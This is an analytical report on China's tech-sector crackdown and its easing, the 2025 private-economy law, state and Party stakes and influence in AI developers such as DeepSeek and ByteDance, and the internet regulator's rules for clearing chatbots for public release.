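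When the government reversed course, it mainly eased enforcement. The privacy law, the rules on foreign listings and the larger antitrust bureau all survived, as The China Story's essay expected. The tutoring order and the limit on children's gaming also stayed in force after the government changed its tone in 2022. Yan mentions that Zhang applies her model to tutoring too, and the years of neglect followed by a drastic order do fit it. But the order outlasted the campaign, perhaps because officials find it harder to abandon a policy that Xi's commission approved in detail.

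It is also doubtful that the leaders eased late because they didn't know about the damage, since anyone could see the fall in the companies' share prices. The leaders may have learned more slowly about cancelled start-ups and lost jobs, which is the best defence of Zhang's sixth step. Or they may have known about the damage and accepted it until the wider economy weakened.

### Allowed or designed?

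Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that China's leaders designed an action with the weaker claim that they allowed it. They designed it if they chose the target, the method and roughly the severity before an agency acted. They allowed it if they announced a general aim and left the rest to others, or learned of the action afterwards and didn't stop it. Xi could have prevented the action in either case, so his power to veto it doesn't show which happened.

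The tutoring ban was designed at the top in the sense that Xi's commission approved the order itself. The halt of Ant's share sale was less centrally designed. Xi probably at least approved it, but the regulators wrote the lending rules and later decided how Ant had to change. In Alibaba's case, the leadership had made action against monopolies a priority, and the published evidence suggests that SAMR chose which conduct to penalize, which legal article to apply and the 4% rate for the fine. SAMR may well have asked for approval before announcing a fine of that size, but no document shows this.

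The evidence of a plan from the top is weakest for Didi. The CAC opened its review before the Party and the State Council announced any new policy on overseas listings. Other agencies joined two weeks later, so somebody senior had probably endorsed the review by then, but the CAC may have started it on its own.

An agency can also misjudge what the leadership will allow. In December 2023 the press and publication agency that had limited children's gaming published draft rules to curb spending in online games. Tencent's shares fell about 12% in a day. The agency promised within a day to reconsider the rules, and the draft disappeared from its website in January. Reuters reported that Feng Shixin, the propaganda official in charge of publishing, had lost his post.

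## Why did Beijing ease, and did the companies gain any power?

Chinese leaders began to ease the crackdown in March 2022, when share prices were collapsing. Several of their later promises to private companies also followed bad economic news. The companies had some influence because the leadership needed the growth and jobs they provided. But the companies won no right to refuse an order, and regulators kept most of the powers they had gained since 2020. The private-sector law of 2025 mainly restrains local officials and would probably have changed little for Ant, Alibaba or Didi.

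### The change of tone in 2022

On 16 March 2022 Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability and development committee, which had taken part in tightening the rules on Ant in October 2020. According to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee told ministries to finish rectifying the large platform companies "as soon as possible" and to make regulation transparent and predictable. It wanted "green lights" as well as "red lights", so that companies would know what was allowed and what was not. It also told agencies to coordinate with the financial regulators before announcing any policy that would significantly affect the stock market.

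That last instruction was close to an admission that agencies had been surprising investors and one another, as the CAC had with its review of Didi.

The committee met hurriedly after Chinese shares and bonds fell by margins not seen since 2008, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing's message to financial markets*. That paper described the committee's statement as a reaction to the sell-off, which it attributed to regulation and several other causes, including the Omicron outbreak, defaults by property developers and the threat that the United States would delist Chinese companies. *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* (Levine and Li, 2022) also described the meeting as urgent and said it was prompted by falling shares and slowing growth.

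The governor of the People's Bank of China held a meeting at noon the same day to pass on the committee's instructions. But SAMR was still promising strong regulation of platforms on 1 April, according to China Banking News. The newsletter Sinocism had warned in March that Liu's meeting might be an adjustment to calm the markets and not a real change of policy.

The Politburo removed some of that doubt on 29 April, at a meeting chaired by Xi. According to Xinhua's official account, *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022), the leaders promised to complete the rectification of platforms, move to "regularized supervision" and introduce specific measures to support the industry. *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy* (Yao and Zhu, 2022) linked the promise to Covid lockdowns that were damaging growth. But although the leaders were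 willing to ease pressure on technology companies to help the economy, they insisted at the same meeting on keeping the "dynamic zero" policy behind those lockdowns, which was hurting the economy more directly.

"Regular supervision" has no precise legal meaning. Liu Hang and Wu Hemao, two academics writing for the business school CEIBS, divided it into strict rules to protect personal information, cooperation between regulators and platforms, and competition enforcement. Those categories cover almost everything regulators had been doing in 2021. The phrase implied fewer surprises but did not reduce the regulators' powers.

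By December 2022 the leadership's language had changed too. China Daily (2022) compared three annual economic policy conferences. In 2020 the leaders promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", and in 2021 they wanted "traffic lights" to stop "barbaric growth". In 2022 they wanted platform companies to lead development, create jobs and compete abroad. Pekingnology's *Full text & analysis* points out that the 2022 statement did not mention antitrust.

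Xi's speech to that conference, later published as *Major Issues in Economic Work* (2023), helps explain the change. He said private investment expectations were low and complained about "plainly false speculation" that China was abandoning the market economy. His own government's actions had encouraged these doubts, which had evidently become a problem for him.

### What the crackdown cost

Alibaba, Didi, Ant and Meituan paid about $5.5 billion in fines in total. By press estimates, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, nearly 200 times as much. Investors were mostly reacting to the prospect of slower growth and further intervention, and to events unrelated to the crackdown, such as lockdowns and tension with the United States.

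Researchers usually separate these causes with an event study. They take the change in a company's share price on the day news of one policy came out, subtract the movement of the wider market, and attribute the rest to the news. The clearest cases in the crackdown concerned single industries. When the tutoring order leaked, for instance, shares of New Oriental and TAL halved in a day, and general worry about China could not have caused that.

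The effect of the 2022 announcements is harder to isolate. On 16 March the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong, where many of the internet companies are listed, rose 9.08%, while the Shanghai index rose 3.48%, China Daily reported. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is a crude estimate of how much of the rise was specific to Hong Kong. The softer line on platforms can't explain all of that difference, because Liu's committee also promised support for overseas listings, the property sector and the Hong Kong market itself.

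The Politburo's statement is a somewhat better test. On 29 April Alibaba's shares rose 15.7% and Tencent's 11.1% (Lu, 2022, *Alibaba, Tencent, Other Chinese Internet Giants Soar as Gov't Pledges Support*). The Politburo also promised general economic support that day, so these figures probably overstate the effect of what it said about platforms. Even so, investors seem to have thought that policy was a large part of the companies' problems.

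The rise was small compared with the losses. Alibaba's shares lost roughly three quarters of their value over the whole crackdown. A share that fell from 100 to 25 and then rose 15.7% would be at about 29.

Share prices also leave out most of the cost to the wider economy, such as companies never founded and staff never hired. The crackdown could in principle have helped or hurt start-ups. A new shopping site gains if Alibaba can no longer forbid merchants to join it, but its founders lose if SAMR makes it harder for Alibaba or Tencent to buy them out.

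Private investment was weak even after Beijing eased. In the first half of 2023, more than a year after Liu's meeting, it fell 0.2% while state investment rose 8.1%, according to Beijing Review. The crackdown explains only some of that gap, because a good part of private investment in China goes into property, which was also in a slump. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, attributed the poor performance of private companies to both tighter regulation and recession. These figures don't isolate the crackdown's effect, but they suggest that ending it was not enough to restore confidence.

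### Thirty-one points and a front row

On 19 July 2023, twelve days after the fine on Ant, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a 31-point plan for private companies. On 17 July China had reported weak growth and record youth unemployment. The leadership had approved the plan on 14 July, so the published figures did not cause it, but officials would have known for some time that the economy was weak.

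Pekingnology's *New Top Document Promoting China's Private Economy* is a translation of the plan. Under point 13, regulators should publish their standards, avoid selective enforcement and spare first-time offenders who quickly correct minor breaches. Under point 9, they should allow reasonable transition periods when policies change. Point 20 is a promise to publish examples of "green light" investments and to help platform companies compete abroad. Point 29 places the whole effort under the Party's centralised leadership.

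A company could not take any of this to court. Pekingnology described such documents as marching orders for ministries and local governments to rewrite their own rules. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, publicly praised the plan the same evening. His praise is poor evidence that he believed it, since he could hardly have said anything else when his company had just come through the crackdown.

Xi made the next gesture himself on 17 February 2025, when he met private entrepreneurs in Beijing with the premier and two other members of the Party's top committee present. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names the six entrepreneurs who spoke. They led Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. None of the six ran a platform company that regulators had punished.

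State television footage showed the platform founders Jack Ma and Pony Ma in the audience, along with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek (CGTN, 2025). Fortune (2025) also reported that Wang Xing of Meituan attended. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that Jack Ma, Pony Ma and Liang sat in the front row.

RIETI interpreted Jack Ma's presence as a signal that the government was moving from strict regulation to support, and Liang's as proof that AI had become a core part of national strategy. Both readings are plausible. The seating also showed that Xi could readmit Ma, whose share sale the government had cancelled, without apologising or letting him speak.

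Xi promised the entrepreneurs equal access to resources, help collecting unpaid bills, and action against arbitrary fines, inspections and seizures. He said the Party's basic policies on the private sector "cannot and will not be changed". He also called the sector's difficulties "localized rather than systemic", which implied that the central leadership had not caused them.

In return he asked private companies to concentrate on their core business, strengthen the "real economy", innovate, regulate their shareholders' conduct, give to charity and promote common prosperity. He asked entrepreneurs to love their country and serve it. He also warned that any company that broke the law would be punished, whoever owned it. His requests are a mild form of steering power. Xi set no targets, but those present could work out what kinds of project he would favor.

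In August the Party journal Qiushi published an article by Xi repeating the promise that the policies would not change, China Information News (2025) reported. Leaders had by then been giving similar assurances for more than three years, probably because companies had not believed the first ones.

### What the 2025 law binds the state to

The Private Economy Promotion Law was supposed to make the promises more durable. The legislature adopted it on 30 April 2025 after three readings in about five months, and it took effect on 20 May. NPC Observer lists the justice ministry, the NDRC and the legislature's legal staff as its main drafters. Wang Zhenjiang, a vice-minister of justice, told a press conference on 8 May that private companies faced difficulties partly because officials had not carried out existing policies properly, and that the government needed to turn those policies into law.

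The state broadcaster CGTN argued that the Private Economy Promotion Law turned fair competition from a policy goal into a right that private companies could assert. In the best independent analysis, *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, Horsley (2025) found little new in the substance and thought that the law mostly reinforced rules that officials were already supposed to follow.

The final text contains real prohibitions. Article 12 entitles private companies to equal treatment under policies that support development. Article 45 bars officials from applying new laws and official documents retroactively. Article 61 forbids unlawful fees and fines, in wording close to that of a law that already lets companies sue government agencies. Articles 71 to 73 provide for personal sanctions against officials who treat private companies unlawfully. The law also strictly prohibits selective enforcement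 (The Diplomat, 2025).

Horsley found that the law lacks a way to make the government comply. An earlier draft required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to the legislatures on their support for private business, but the drafters dropped this without explanation. They also left out a record, proposed in the 2023 plan, of government bodies that break contracts, leave bills unpaid or ignore court judgments. Companies can complain or sue, but most avoid suing their regulators, just as Alibaba chose not to in 2021. A Caixin commentary, *China's New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025), also found the law's standards unclear and enforcement difficult.

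The law requires compensation in some cases, such as when the government, acting in the public interest, breaks a specific commitment to a specific company. It provides none when a general policy change destroys a business, as in Horsley's example of the tutoring ban. Foreign investors have more formal protection, because China has promised to compensate them for indirect expropriation in more than 150 investment agreements.

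Had the law been in force during the crackdown, it would have helped the companies in only a few places:

- **Ant:** The law would hardly have helped. The exchange relied on its existing listing rules, and the draft lending rules gave companies time to comply.
- **Alibaba:** It could have complained of selective enforcement, since SAMR had tolerated exclusive contracts for years. But it would have had to sue the agency, and its conduct would still have been illegal.
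- **Didi:** Article 45 would have strengthened the objection that the CAC applied the privacy law to conduct that predated it. But a ban on retroactivity already existed in China's law on legislation, and Didi did not use it to fight the fine.

The law's drafters were mostly worried about local officials. Chen, in *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement*, describes how the final version gave more weight to complaints about officials in one locality pursuing companies based in another. For a factory owner, this may be the most valuable part of the law. It also suits the central government, which gains a tool for disciplining local officials while giving up very little of its own freedom.

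### Three readings of the retreat

Some see the easing as proof that companies and markets have bargaining power. The timing supports this view, since Liu's committee met during a market collapse and the Politburo acted during the lockdowns. The best example is the 2023 draft rules on online game spending, which regulators promised to reconsider as soon as Tencent's shares fell.

Chinese companies did not openly bargain in the usual sense of withholding something until they got better terms. Their investors sold shares and their managers postponed spending, each for their own reasons, and the government responded to the combined effect. This gave individual companies little protection. The CAC fined Didi nearly three months after the Politburo had promised the industry support, when Didi had already lost most of its value. The leadership also decided which harms it would accept, as its attachment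 to zero-Covid shows.

Another reading is that Xi can start and stop such campaigns as he likes. He chaired the April 2022 Politburo meeting, and Bloomberg's *China's Central Bank Pledges 'Normalized' Supervision for Tech Platforms* (2022) reported that the central bank was soon repeating the Politburo's phrases. No court or legislature had to agree to the change.

Xi could order officials to stop issuing fines, but he could not order founders to start companies or funds to back them, and private investment was still falling in mid-2023. Restrictions that a leader can lift quickly may have effects that take years to undo. This gives companies as a group some influence over Xi, but only when he cares about growth.

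The third reading is that the campaign ended because it had achieved its aims. Officials prefer this reading, since "completing rectification" implies success. Ruihan Huang also argued in ChinaFile in 2022 that the crackdown had ended but the regulations were "here to stay". He traced the crackdown to the creation of SAMR in 2018, and thought 2021 was a calmer year for it than the years before and after.

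The new rules and the larger antitrust bureau survived, which is good evidence for Huang's account, but the dates count against it. In March 2022 the CAC had not yet decided Didi's case, Ant's restructuring had more than a year to run, and SAMR would supervise Alibaba until August 2024. Liu would not have needed to tell the regulators to hurry if they had already finished.

### Price wars in food delivery

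The three readings predict different things about what regulators would do once the industry was back in favour. If the companies had gained power, SAMR should have left them alone, or backed down when they resisted. If the campaign had become routine, SAMR should have kept intervening, but with more warning and less damage. If everything depended on Xi's wishes, SAMR's targets should have followed his current priorities.

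Competition in food delivery tested the companies' power in 2025. The online retailer JD.com entered a market that Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me dominated, and the three spent heavily on discounts. On 13 May SAMR and four other bodies summoned the companies over their competition and their treatment of merchants and delivery riders. On 18 July SAMR summoned them again and told them to compete "rationally". It removed no apps and announced no fines at either meeting.

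The procedure was much gentler than in 2021, which favours the routine reading, but SAMR's request followed Xi's priorities. In 2021 SAMR had punished Alibaba and Meituan for preventing competition, and now it was asking Meituan and its competitors to compete less fiercely on price. Xi had been campaigning against "involution", the official term for self-destructive competition, and his Qiushi article that August urged private companies to avoid price wars, according to PolicyCN's *Xi's sustained support for private economy's 'high-quality development'*. A price war can hurt restaurants and riders, so SAMR had its own reasons to intervene. But because customers were getting cheap meals, a regulator concerned only with competition might have waited longer.

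SAMR went further in January 2026, when the State Council's antitrust office, which it staffs, began an inquiry into competition in food delivery. That month SAMR also opened an investigation of the travel company Trip.com for abuse of dominance, the same kind of case it had brought against Alibaba. Both actions are ordinary tools of competition law that agencies elsewhere also use, and both are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies came out of the crackdown with the power to keep regulators away.

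The routine reading therefore best describes enforcement since 2022, while the bargaining reading better explains the timing of the retreat. The companies benefited because the government became more worried about frightening investors, but that worry could fade if growth recovered or if the leadership came to see a company as a threat. The companies also learned to consider what officials want before being asked. This habit is harder to observe than a fine, and it matters a good deal for the companies that now build AI models.

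## Who owns, votes and sits inside China's AI developers?

Besides fining companies and banning their apps from app stores, the Chinese state can influence them from inside, through a Communist Party committee, a tiny shareholding with special rights, or an ordinary investment. These channels look fairly weak at the AI start-ups. The founder of DeepSeek, the best known of them, controls nearly all its votes, and the state's stakes in the others are mostly small or indirect. The state has more formal power inside ByteDance, which owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok and also trains AI models. Some analysts think such powers hardly matter, because the companies do what the state wants without being asked.

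### What a Party committee decides

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate it. In state-owned companies these organisations dominate major decisions, according to Zeng's *Corporate Governance in China*. In private companies they carry out Party policy and work through the trade union and the Communist Youth League, according to The Diplomat's *Politics in the Boardroom* (2019). MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020) found that they were less common in private companies than one might expect under Xi. Asia Times reported that in the same year the official federation of private businesses urged companies to let the Party lead on personnel, so that managers could not promote "whomever they like". This request suggests that most companies were not already doing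 so.

Johnson makes the strongest case that a Party committee can run a large technology company. His main evidence is a 2018 essay by Shao Xiaofeng, Alibaba's Party secretary, in a magazine of the Central Committee's General Office. Shao was a police investigator in Hangzhou before joining Alibaba in 2005. He wrote that he was responsible for Alibaba's strategic decisions and business direction, and that he convened the Alibaba Partnership, the group of senior managers that appoints most of the board. He also wrote that the company had 7,000 Party members, who held most of the key management jobs. Johnson concludes that Alibaba is "effectively state-controlled", though he does not think the Party micromanages its technology.

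Shao's essay is good evidence that a powerful Alibaba executive was also Party secretary. It is weaker evidence that his power came from the Party post, because he had already been Jack Ma's special assistant and president of Alipay. He was also writing for Party superiors, who would have liked to read that the Party mattered at Alibaba. Johnson accepts that Shao may have exaggerated, and that he himself relies on many online sources that nobody can independently verify.

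Later events are a bigger problem for Johnson's conclusion. If Shao's committee was directing Alibaba's strategy by 2018, it was directing a company that forced merchants into exclusive contracts, for which the state fined Alibaba in 2021. Ant also had a Party committee, which did not prevent the speech that angered financial regulators. The committees may have had influence and used it badly, or local Party officials may have wanted different things from the leadership in Beijing. Either way, having a Party committee did not guarantee that a company would do what the top leaders wanted.

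At Ant, Johnson found the Party committee involved in government relations, ethics and compliance. One of its deputy secretaries had been the executive in charge of government affairs. The Party committee of an Alibaba software subsidiary in Beijing reports to a local Party body there, not to Alibaba's own committee in Hangzhou. Johnson says the local body controls appointments to the subsidiary's leadership. That would be a serious power if it covered managers as well as Party posts, but he finds it difficult to say what the arrangement means in practice.

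The best evidence of Party members overseeing daily operations comes from ByteDance. In 2020 the Beijing branch of the CAC, the internet regulator, got the company to set up an "internet content security committee". Party members were to act as "gatekeepers" over editing, technology, products and marketing. The regulator also wanted one person to be Party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice-president at once. This is close to operating control, but only over what people may publish. Chatbots also produce text for millions of people, so officials could plausibly extend the arrangement to AI products.

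Party discipline targets people rather than companies. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members for corruption and disloyalty and can detain them. Johnson says it led the dismantling of Anbang, an insurer, and HNA, a conglomerate. In 2021 the commission announced that it would also pursue people who pay bribes, which puts businesspeople outside the Party at risk.

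The commission's direct hold over AI founders seems limited. The ownership-data company WireScreen examined a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found seven marked as Party members (*Built and Owned*, 2026). Most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors, and only one was a chief executive. The true number of members may be higher, since the Party publishes no membership register. The list also omits engineers and middle managers, many of whom may belong to the Party.

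### One per cent with special rights

In April 2021 state investors took a 1% stake in the ByteDance subsidiary now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. The CAC, the state broadcaster and the commission that oversees state companies are the largest owners behind the stake. An investor with 1% can normally do very little. But Wu Shugang, a CAC official, joined the subsidiary's board, and Johnson relays a Financial Times review of the company's charter that described his rights:

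- He has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits.
- He votes on the appointment and pay of the group's top three executives.
- He can appoint the editor-in-chief and the chair of a content safety committee.

The last of these matters most for what users see, because an editor-in-chief makes decisions every day. The others mostly give Wu a voice, and perhaps a veto, in decisions that other people prepare. Outsiders don't know how often he has used these powers.

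TikTok's chief executive told American senators that the subsidiary needed the state stake to get a news licence for its Chinese apps, and that the subsidiary owns no part of TikTok. If so, the state used its power over licences to get ByteDance to accept the golden share and an official inside the company. That official gained rights that a fine could not have provided.

In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the CAC had also taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The rights attached to the ByteDance stake are better documented. Both stakes are in subsidiaries, so neither shows by itself that the state can direct how the parent company trains its AI models.

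### DeepSeek's money and DeepSeek's votes

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company took no outside money until June 2026. In that first round, Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, and the deal valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). There had been talk that the state's main chip investment fund would lead the round instead.

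TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) listed the main outside investors:

- Tencent: 10 billion yuan
- CATL, a battery maker: 5 billion yuan
- JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital: 3 billion yuan each
- The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund: 1 billion yuan

Under the deal's unusual terms, every investor except the national AI fund put money into a limited partnership, in which one partner manages and the others mostly just supply capital. Liang managed it, and his investors got no votes and could not sell for five years. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. The Information reported these terms, and Reuters relayed them in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify them.

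At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, a billion yuan buys about 0.25% of DeepSeek, and WireScreen traced a state stake of 0.28%. Liang could always outvote the fund. The reports mention no veto, board seat or right to appoint anyone, so the stake looks weaker than the 1% in ByteDance's subsidiary. But the fund is now a shareholder in its own right, which could matter if the state later asks for more. The fund's own rules may also have barred it from buying shares without votes, in which case the exception would be little evidence of DeepSeek's politics.

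A second funding round followed within months. DeepSeek had not announced its terms by late November, but the company registry confirms that the round took place. A new partnership with 31 new partners holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's main company, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. According to press reports, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, bringing its value to 615.5 billion. The amount raised is 17.1% of that value, close to the registered stake, so the reported amounts are probably about right.

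The investors again have no votes. A firm that Liang controls owns only 0.0001% of the new partnership, but 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* describes it as the managing partner, so it decides how the partnership votes. Liang's own stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to registry filings cited in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). With the new partnership's shares, he controls about 85% of the votes, not counting those held by the June partnership.

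State investors provided around 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, against 2% of the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed another report in The Information. 世界新聞網 puts the state share of the second round at more than a fifth. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, and China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money.

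A rough estimate of the state's economic interest in DeepSeek follows from these figures:

27% × 17.265% = 4.7%

Adding the national fund's earlier stake, slightly diluted, brings the state's total to about 4.9%, or about 3.7% if the state took one fifth of the round. The state's share of any future profit therefore rose more than tenfold in under six months, while its known share of the votes fell slightly.

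According to 世界新聞網, some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership structure. DeepSeek did not need their money. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reported that the round doubled in about half a month at an unchanged price. Investing in DeepSeek has not given the state a say in how the company is run, at least while investor demand is strong.

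### State pension money and Tencent's many bets

The state's economic interest in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is larger but less direct. None of the 13 registered shareholders of its Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen traced the shareholders' owners and found 18 government bodies that indirectly hold a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%. Others include Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou.

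The method multiplies stakes along a chain. If a pension fund owns 40% of an investment fund, and the investment fund owns 10% of a start-up, the pension fund has a 4% interest in the start-up. But the investment fund's manager normally casts the votes for the whole 10%. The 18.1% therefore measures who would profit if Moonshot succeeds, and is weak evidence of who can tell its founder, Yang Zhilin, what to do. WireScreen sells this kind of tracing, so it has a commercial reason to present hidden ownership as important. Its figures cover only the Chinese company and leave out shares held through Moonshot's offshore parent.

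WireScreen could draw on listing documents for MiniMax and Zhipu, the two developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table combines WireScreen's figures with the later ones for DeepSeek.

| Developer | Founders' economic stake | Who has the votes | State's economic stake | Tencent and Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 67.4% | Liang, nearly all | Roughly 4% to 5% (estimate) | Tencent, without votes |
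| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Beijing company | Founder has a majority of the Beijing company's shares | 18.1%, all indirect | Both |
| MiniMax | 22.7% | Founder, 72.1% at listing | No figure | Alibaba 12.6%, Tencent a stake |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | The same eight are the largest bloc | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent |

MiniMax and DeepSeek both separate voting power from financial stakes, MiniMax through shares that carry extra votes and DeepSeek through partnerships. A fifth start-up, StepFun in Shanghai, took money from city-owned investors in January 2026, but the size of their stakes isn't public.

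Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both train competing models. They probably want a share of the profits if a start-up beats them. But Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over two rounds without gaining a vote, and although Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, the founder can outvote everyone else. Alibaba may have more influence at Moonshot, where press estimates of its stake range from the mid-teens to 36%, though the company has confirmed none of them.

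Small stakes without votes are also much less likely to need SAMR's approval, because they bring no control. SAMR fined both companies in 2021 over acquisitions they had not reported. Such stakes also limit the state's options, since Tencent would have no votes to cast against Liang even if officials put pressure on it.

### Obedience or good business?

In *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (2026), Christopher Nye and Charles Sun argue that the main change since the crackdown has been in how technology companies behave, rather than in formal powers of this kind. Companies now practise what they call "proactive alignment", fitting their plans to the state's goals before anyone orders them to. They say older companies like Alibaba learned this from punishment, while DeepSeek and Zhipu were built that way from the start. Companies align partly because the state controls much of what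 they need, including subsidised computing. Nye and Sun's strongest claim is that alignment has become the companies' main objective, ahead of profit.

A company following Beijing's wishes and a company chasing profit would often do the same thing. Beijing wants Chinese companies to lead in AI, and so do their shareholders. Better evidence of Beijing's influence would be cases where a company lost money by following the government's wishes, or changed course when policy changed and the market did not.

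Alibaba's investment plan does badly on this test. On 24 February 2025, a week after Xi met leading entrepreneurs, the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Nye and Sun treat the plan as a response to Xi, but Alibaba could hardly have planned spending on that scale in a week, and by their own figures its AI products had been growing at triple-digit rates since 2023. Its managers said they could not install servers fast enough to fill orders. Nye and Sun attribute much of that demand to public bodies and companies tied to the state, without giving a figure. Cloud companies abroad, which had no instructions from Xi, were also building data centres. The meeting may have influenced when Alibaba announced the plan more than how much it promised to spend.

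There is another reason to doubt Nye and Sun's view that ByteDance put politics before profit in its TikTok deal. ByteDance gave American investors a majority of TikTok's US business but kept control of the recommendation algorithm. Chinese export rules already restricted transfer of the algorithm, so ByteDance was obeying an existing rule. It also had a commercial reason to keep the algorithm, which was its most valuable asset.

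DeepSeek is harder to judge. Many Chinese investors blamed computerised trading for their losses, which was making High-Flyer's trading business politically awkward. In April 2023 the fund announced that it would concentrate on general AI, and ten months later the stock exchanges publicly censured another large trading fund. Liang may have expected such trouble. But High-Flyer had been buying AI chips since 2019, which suggests an older interest, and he told investors in 2026 that he cared only about making models more intelligent.

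Nye and Sun also point out that DeepSeek published its models under a very permissive licence before any policy asked for it, and that the government endorsed open-source AI in March 2026. This order of events could equally mean that the government adopted an idea that had worked. If any action the state later approves of counts as alignment, every successful company will count as aligned.

The funding rounds are better evidence, because Liang had a choice. In June he limited state investors to about 2% of the money, which he probably would not have done if his first aim had been to please Beijing. In the autumn he had more offers than he needed and still took over a quarter of the money from state investors. He may have wanted political protection, but he may also have had commercial reasons, since China Mobile and China Telecom are potential customers with large networks. He did not give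 up the votes in either round.

Tencent is the clearest case of a company paying for political safety. In April 2021 it set aside money for social programmes, and in August it pledged the same amount again for common prosperity. Johnson calculated that the two sums together exceeded its profit for the first half of the year. No ordinary business plan would explain spending on that scale. But regulators were investigating Tencent at the time, which is not true of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

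From 2015 the Party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. Nearly 6% of private companies had done the same by 2018, according to Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2020), although they had no duty to and the change brought them no obvious commercial benefit. So some companies signal loyalty without an order, but most did not, and about a tenth of the state companies ignored the order. The study covers the years before the crackdown, and repeating it today would show whether fear has made such signals more common.

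Nye and Sun contrast their argument with a February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which they say describes a "hybrid model" in which Beijing governs private companies through permanent oversight, legal promises and small golden shares. This model fits ByteDance well because the state wanted control over its news and video and wrote specific rights into a charter. It fits DeepSeek less well because the national fund's stake carries a vote but no known special rights. Proactive alignment could explain why Beijing has not asked for more, but the state may simply want DeepSeek to succeed and see no reason to interfere yet.

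DeepSeek's planned share sale in Shanghai may partly clarify who controls the company. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible listing in 2027, and a prospectus should describe the rights of the national fund and of Liang's partnerships. It may include less about the Party. Ant's prospectus first mentioned the Communist Party about 620 pages in, in the title of a document listed in an appendix.

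## Who decides which AI models may be released in China?

The CAC, China's internet regulator, decides whether the public may use an AI start-up's chatbot, even though the state has few votes inside these companies. Developers must file new chatbots with the CAC, which mainly checks how they answer political questions. The agency built this procedure largely from rules for recommendation algorithms that it wrote during the crackdown. It has much less say over models that never reach the public, because the main regulation on generative AI exempts companies that train a model and use it only internally.

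### From video feeds to chatbots

The first rules covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or product a user sees. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021, eight weeks after it opened its review of Didi, and the provisions took effect on 1 March 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Registration requirement in Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations*. The draft put the CAC in sole charge. By the final text, the industry ministry, the police ministry and SAMR had joined it, according to *Translation*, an English version of the provisions by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022).

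Platforms now had to promote "positive energy", a requirement the Carnegie Endowment considered too vague to enforce. The more lasting result was a register in which companies must describe their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. The register also gave staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) practice in questioning developers about how their products work.

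The next rules dealt with "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes and similar media. The CAC drafted them in January 2022 and adopted them that November with the approval of the industry and police ministries. They took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers had to label doctored content and make it traceable, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet censors target deepfake tech to curb online disinformation*. In June 2023 the CAC listed 41 registered providers. The list included Baidu's PLATO large model, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023). A large language model was therefore on a government register before China had any rules specifically for chatbots.

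China's generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023. In March 2025 regulators also required AI-generated content to carry both a visible notice and hidden metadata, starting that September.

In December 2025 the government published draft rules on human-like services, such as MiniMax's companion chatbot Xingye. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a ban on "design goals of replacing social interaction". Companies would also have to build emotional profiles of users so they could intervene if someone seemed likely to harm themselves. Shortly before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

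The CAC holds most of the resulting powers, and only some of them came from the crackdown:

| Power | Who holds it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Assess online services that could sway or mobilise the public | CAC | Before the crackdown, in rules of 2018 |
| Keep a register of algorithms | CAC | During it, drafted in August 2021 |
| Investigate data sent abroad | CAC | During it, under the data laws of 2021 |
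| Clear generative AI services for public use | CAC | After it, using the register and the 2018 assessments |
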